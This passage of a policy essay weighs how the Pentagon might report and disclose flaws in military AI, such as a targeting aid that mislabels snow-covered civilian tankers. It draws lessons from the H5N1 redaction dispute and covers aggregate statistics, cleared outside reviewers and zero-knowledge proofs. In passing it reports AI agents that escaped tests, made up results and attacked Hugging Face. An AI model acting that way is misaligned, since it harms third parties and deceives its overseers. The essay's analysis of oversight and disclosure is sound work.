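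Finally, the programme does not guarantee any information to other companies or the public. It is supposed to emphasise sharing lessons, but only "as appropriate", and the official would decide when to issue alerts. Some discretion is necessary because an alert about a flaw involving snow could reach an enemy. But TWA's pilots did not hear what United's pilots knew, and a supplier could likewise not hear about a flaw that its model shares with a competitor's. The Pentagon could send suitable warnings through GIDEP, whose members have handled restricted reports for decades, although many AI companies may not belong to it. Competitors are more likely to meet in industry-run exchanges.

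### The snow problem in the programme

If Congress enacts the House draft unchanged, whether A's engineer can report with protection will depend on how B obtained the model. If B bought it from A for the targeting aid, A is probably a subcontractor and the protected process would cover her. If B downloaded an open model that A had published, A may have no contract with anyone in the chain, and the process may not cover her.

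She reports that the model called three of ten snow-covered tankers military. The official then asks A for more winter photographs, B for the version number and its tuning data, and the unit for its January logs. Neither she nor the unit could do this alone. The photographs show how often A's model fails, B's records show whether the aid still uses that version, and the logs show whether the odd identifications came on snowy days. If the unit did not keep its logs, he has only the laboratory evidence.

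He then has to choose the level of the response. The aid is one product, so he might call it a programme-level problem, tell its users not to trust vehicle labels in snow and ask B to retest it. If he finds that two other systems contain A's model, a department-wide response makes more sense. All three might have to stop work until someone confirms that the mitigations are in place. The corrective plan should probably start with a warning to users, which could be ready long before a retrained model.

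The unit might also report first. Suppose an analyst compares a "military fuel truck" with a second image, sees a heating company's name on its side and removes it from the target list. Under the draft this is a near miss, and the official would learn from her report that the flaw had almost caused a strike, which the engineer's photographs could not show. But the analyst has to recognise the event as an AI failure and find time to report it during a campaign that may involve hundreds of strikes a day.

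The motorway operator is neither a contractor nor a member of the armed forces, so the protected process does not include it. Another section of the House committee's bill, "Federal contractor vulnerability disclosure policy", might give outsiders a way to report flaws to companies such as B. But the operator does not know that B exists, and the draft does not require anyone to tell the operator what the official finds out about the model that counts its traffic.

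## What could be published, and how

A restricted warning about snow-covered tankers can reach soldiers and suppliers, but not voters, taxpayers or most owners of civilian software. These groups have reason to know about the flaw, though they don't need the whole test report.

| Purpose | What people need to know | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a system is safe and lawful | What kind of mistake it makes, whom the mistake endangers, and how soon the army warned its units | The product's version number and the images that fool it |
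| Judge whether the money was well spent | Whether the product did what the contract required, and what the repair costs | The technical cause |
| Find out whether a civilian product has the same flaw | The conditions in which the model fails, and a test to run | Anything about the military system |

The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to avoid hitting civilians. An army that knew its targeting aid mislabelled civilian trucks in snow, and warned nobody, would struggle to claim that it had taken those precautions. Outsiders can judge this from a few dates and a description of the error, without seeing any photographs.

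Owners of civilian products need technical detail but no military detail, while voters and taxpayers need mostly military detail and little technical detail. A publication is most dangerous when it includes both, because it then links a particular fault to a particular weapon.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists have already tried to publish only part of a dangerous finding. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread between people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Health officials could learn from the results that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, but someone might have used the methods to make one.

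The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out key details, which would go only to people who needed them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The board had no legal power over publication, but both journals agreed. *Science* agreed on condition that the government provide a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked.

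The government promised to set up such a channel but could not do it in time. Experts whom the World Health Organization convened in February 2012 concluded that nobody could devise one quickly, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) also describes a diplomatic obstacle. Countries share flu samples under an agreement that promises them the benefits of the research, and some might have stopped sharing if the results were restricted. CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons also triggered export controls, which would have made it illegal to share the redacted parts of the papers.

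In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research soon and might help health officials watch for dangerous mutations, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse.

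It is hard to tell how much of the board's reversal was due to the new evidence and how much to the lack of a channel for sharing the details. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. CTV News quotes an unnamed member, possibly also Berns, who said the board would have preferred to keep the redactions. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the reversal. But the majority and the dissenters agreed on the "critical need" for a controlled way to share sensitive findings.

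Withholding the details also let a mistake spread. For months the press and public believed the airborne viruses were as deadly as wild H5N1, and nobody corrected this until March, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. Fouchier said he had not felt able to discuss details while the paper was under review. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and the journal's editors decided that in future they would not redact key details or limit access to selected readers.

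### American policy now, and where the comparison fails

The United States now tries to intervene before anyone does a high-risk biological experiment. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. The administration released the policy on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A single independent panel is to review borderline proposals and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the panel.

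The policy is much weaker on publication. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review of risky papers, and it does not create the channel the board wanted in 2012. It prohibits purely computational research only if a foreign person or institution on a list of concern is involved.

Stopping work early would mostly do harm in the case of AI flaws, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone tests for them. If the Pentagon cancels its winter tests, the targeting aid will still mislabel tankers. Stopping early does make sense for viruses, since an airborne virus that no laboratory makes may never exist. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that early intervention is likely to be more effective than intervention at publication.

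Withholding the method is also less effective for military AI flaws than for bird flu research, because knowing about a flaw can be enough to exploit it. Someone who reads that H5N1 can spread through the air still needs a laboratory and a lot of skill to make it do so, but an enemy who reads that a model fails in snow can attack when snow is forecast. Redaction works better for painted patterns that fool a model, because an army can publish the fact that such patterns work and withhold the patterns themselves.

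The Pentagon already has secure networks and people cleared to use them, which is part of the channel that biologists lacked. But the motorway operator is not on those networks. American export rules also cover technical data about weapons, so a warning to an ally's supplier could face the same kind of obstacle.

A 2005 dispute is in some ways a better comparison. A journal published a paper calculating how many people a terrorist could kill by adding a toxin to the American milk supply, although the government had asked it not to. Like the snow problem, this was a weakness in a system already in use, and the people who could fix it worked for private companies and had no clearances. The case also shows that the government's control is limited. The National Academies found that the First Amendment strongly restricts the government's power to suppress research it did not fund. The Pentagon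 can classify B's tests, but it may have little power to stop a university from publishing research on the same flaw in A's commercial model.

### Naming the kind of flaw

The Pentagon could publicly describe a type of flaw without explaining how to exploit it. It might announce that vision models can mislabel vehicles in weather missing from their training data, without naming the weather, the vehicles or the product. Souly and colleagues similarly published their poisoning results but withheld the code and data.

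Shoker and colleagues argue that research on a model's safety is separate from research on its performance, so rivals can share safety research without revealing how to build a better model. AI companies often release their safety tests for this reason. The argument is weaker for flaws, because a safety finding may be exactly what an enemy wants. It therefore supports publishing a test more strongly than publishing the result.

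A description of a blind spot that is precise enough to help the motorway operator is usually precise enough to help an enemy, and a vaguer one may give neither of them new information. Publishing a test partly avoids this problem. Suppose the Pentagon advises everyone to test vehicle models in ten kinds of weather. The motorway operator can run all ten tests and find the fault. An enemy who has no access to the model and must choose one kind of weather in which to move his trucks has a one in ten chance of guessing right. But if he can buy A's commercial model, he can run the tests too.

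### Publishing totals

Statistics can describe the whole arsenal without identifying any system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives a civilian example: METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 44 incidents in which agents built by large AI companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. The annual report to Congress proposed in the House's draft defence bill would contain similar totals for the Pentagon.

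People can easily misread these totals, because they depend partly on how willing staff are to report errors. Suppose military AI systems made 1,000 serious errors last year, of which staff reported 4 percent, and 800 this year, of which they reported 10 percent. The published total would double from 40 to 80 even though the systems had improved. A newspaper would probably call the increase a crisis, and the official in charge might regret encouraging staff to report.

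Some totals don't have this problem because the Pentagon can count them from its own records. It could publish the share of systems in use that testers have tried in every climate where units operate them, or the typical number of days between a confirmed report and a warning to users. An enemy would learn little from a share of 62 percent, but Congress would learn that more than a third of the systems had gaps in their testing. Small categories would need more care. If the Pentagon reported three weather-related errors in January, and only one vision system was in use somewhere snowy that month, readers could guess which system had failed. A yearly total would make it harder to guess.

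### Waiting until the system retires

Many secrets about a weapon lose their value when the army stops using it. The Obama administration's order on classification already tells officials to set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. If they can't identify an earlier date or event, they normally set a date ten years ahead, though they may choose up to 25 years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed terms for jailbreaks apply the same idea with a much shorter delay.

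A flaw in a learned model can outlast the product it was found in. An army might retire a targeting aid that fails in snow, then buy a replacement with the same flaw because the developer trained both models on much the same photographs. Publishing the old test results would then expose the new system's weakness.

Cattell and colleagues propose storing the samples that prove a flaw, which could help here. The Pentagon would keep the photographs of snow-covered tankers, run them through every vehicle model still in service, and publish the flaw once no model failed badly on them. It would also need to set a final date for publication, because otherwise a supplier could keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing its model. The order has a similar loophole, which lets agencies keep records secret for more than 25 years if the records would reveal current vulnerabilities in systems related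 to national security.

Delayed release would help historians and engineers more than voters, because after ten years the Pentagon would have spent the money and the officials responsible would probably have left. Later release also depends on the responsible office keeping its promise, as the Pentagon's withdrawal of its old test reports shows.

### Outside reviewers who publish a verdict

The Pentagon could instead show everything to a few outsiders with security clearances and let them publish their conclusions. METR argues for something similar in civilian AI. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

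OpenAI allowed a limited version of this after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms.

| | What the reviewers could do | What they could not do |
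|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Read about 1,300 records of the agents' work, question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data | Search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved |
| Questions | Answer seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour | Assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs |
| Publication | Describe the scope and terms of their work, and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important | Publish non-public information that OpenAI wanted removed |

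The reviewers began their report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The Pentagon could copy this statement almost word for word. Readers would then know whether the censor had removed anything important to the conclusions, even without learning what it was.

The repeat visits also improved the evidence. At first the reviewers had about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader one. They still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and ran on one of the models involved in the incident.

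A reviewer's independence is doubtful if the organisation under review decides what the reviewer may examine and publish. A reader of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", after the US federal board that investigates air crashes. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

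Companies have also limited reviewers in other ways. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested an open model for dangerous abilities, OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day as the reviewers' report, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still discussed what the company had not disclosed.

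A general might worry more about leaks, since every outside reviewer is another target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a digital key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a foreign intelligence service would try harder if it expected to find a list of flaws in American weapons. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by making reviewers work at its sites and leave their notes there.

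Requiring clearances would also reduce the risk, but it would let the Pentagon keep out its critics by refusing to clear them. Congress could limit this by choosing the reviewers and the questions itself. It could also require the reviewers to answer the same few questions in every report, such as whether the army had warned every affected unit. Otherwise, reviewers could leave out questions with embarrassing answers, and readers would not know what to make of a short report.

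### Proving a result without showing the model

Cryptography may eventually let a supplier prove that its model passed a test without revealing the model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains why military AI might need this. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. A model gives off no comparable signal. The article calls for verification tools that several parties can trust and that protect privacy, so that no country has to hand over everything.

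One such tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why. Company B could use one like this:

1. B calculates a short digital fingerprint of its model's weights and publishes it. If B changes the weights later, the fingerprint will no longer match.
2. An independent tester chooses 300 photographs. B can't train the model to pass this particular test, because it has already committed itself to the weights.
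3. B runs the model and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint labelled all 300 correctly.
4. Anyone can check the proof on a computer without seeing the weights.

The proof turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations and checks them in places B can't predict. If each check has a 50 percent chance of exposing a false claim, the chance that a false claim by B passes 40 independent checks is less than one in a trillion.

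This certainty covers the arithmetic but not how the system will perform in battle. By the rule of three, 300 correct answers suggest an error rate below 1 percent, but only in conditions like those in the photographs. If the tester keeps the photographs secret, the public cannot check whether any of them show snow. If he publishes them, B can train its next model on them, and he will need new ones. He could instead publish how many photographs show each kind of weather, but the public would have to trust his count.

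Someone also has to check that the model in the fielded aid has the same fingerprint as the one tested, and that the aid's camera works. Outsiders can't check either for a secret system. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it should be easier for a small vision model than for a large language model. For now, it is simpler to have a reviewer with a security clearance watch the test. The reviewer can also notice gaps in the test data, such as a lack of winter photographs.

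### Three notices about the heating-oil trucks

Suppose the Pentagon wants to tell each group what it needs to know about the snow problem. It sends the first notice to operators on a classified network as soon as it has confirmed the problem.

> **For users of the targeting aid, version 4.2.** Do not rely on the aid's vehicle labels when vehicles are covered in snow. The aid can then label civilian heating-oil trucks as military fuel trucks. Check every tanker against a second source before proposing it as a target. Report any wrong label to the programme office and save the logs. This notice applies until the office confirms that the fault is fixed.

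An information exchange marks the second notice amber and sends it to other suppliers, who can pass it to clients who need it.

> This notice is for **developers and integrators of vision models**. Some models may confuse snow-covered civilian and military tankers. A likely cause is a shortage of such images in the training data. We ask you to test your model on at least 300 independent photographs of snow-covered tankers, send us the number of errors within 30 days, and pass this notice to clients who use your model to identify vehicles.

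The third notice goes on a public website after the units have confirmed that they received theirs.

> **For the public.** This year we found that one of our image-recognition systems could mislabel civilian vehicles as military in some weather. We warned its users two days after confirming the fault, and they now check its labels in other ways. We have found no strike that resulted from the fault, but some records are missing. The supplier is paying for the repair. An outside reviewer has checked these statements. We advise anyone using a similar commercial product to test it in every kind of weather in which they rely on it.

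The notices share very few facts in the same detail.

| Fact | Operators | Suppliers | Public | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Yes | No | No | Operators need to know that the notice applies to them |
| Snow and tankers | Yes | Yes | Only "weather" and "vehicles" | Operators and suppliers can't act without these details |
| Likely cause | No | Yes | No | Only people who train models can use it |
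| What to do | A second check | A specific test | A general test | Each group can do something different |
| Harm found and speed of the warning | No | No | Yes | Voters need this to judge the army's conduct |

The public notice mentions that the system mistook civilian vehicles for military ones, although the Pentagon might prefer to write "misidentified vehicles". Without this detail, readers could not tell that the fault endangered civilians. Disclosing it also helps an enemy less than disclosing the opposite error would. If the system overlooked military trucks in snow, an enemy who knew this could move trucks safely. Knowing that it mistakes civilian trucks for military ones mainly lets an enemy use civilian trucks as decoys, and the second check should make that harder.

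A may pass the suppliers' notice on to its client, the motorway operator, as a warning. The operator would then know to ignore its software's reports of army fuel convoys on snowy days, without learning that a targeting aid exists.

An enemy who obtained the suppliers' notice and read it alongside the public one would have good reason to suspect that an American system mislabels tankers in snow. He might have tried snow first anyway, since the press reported years ago that Maven's tools did badly in it. He still would not know which system has the fault, and by then its users would be double-checking every tanker.
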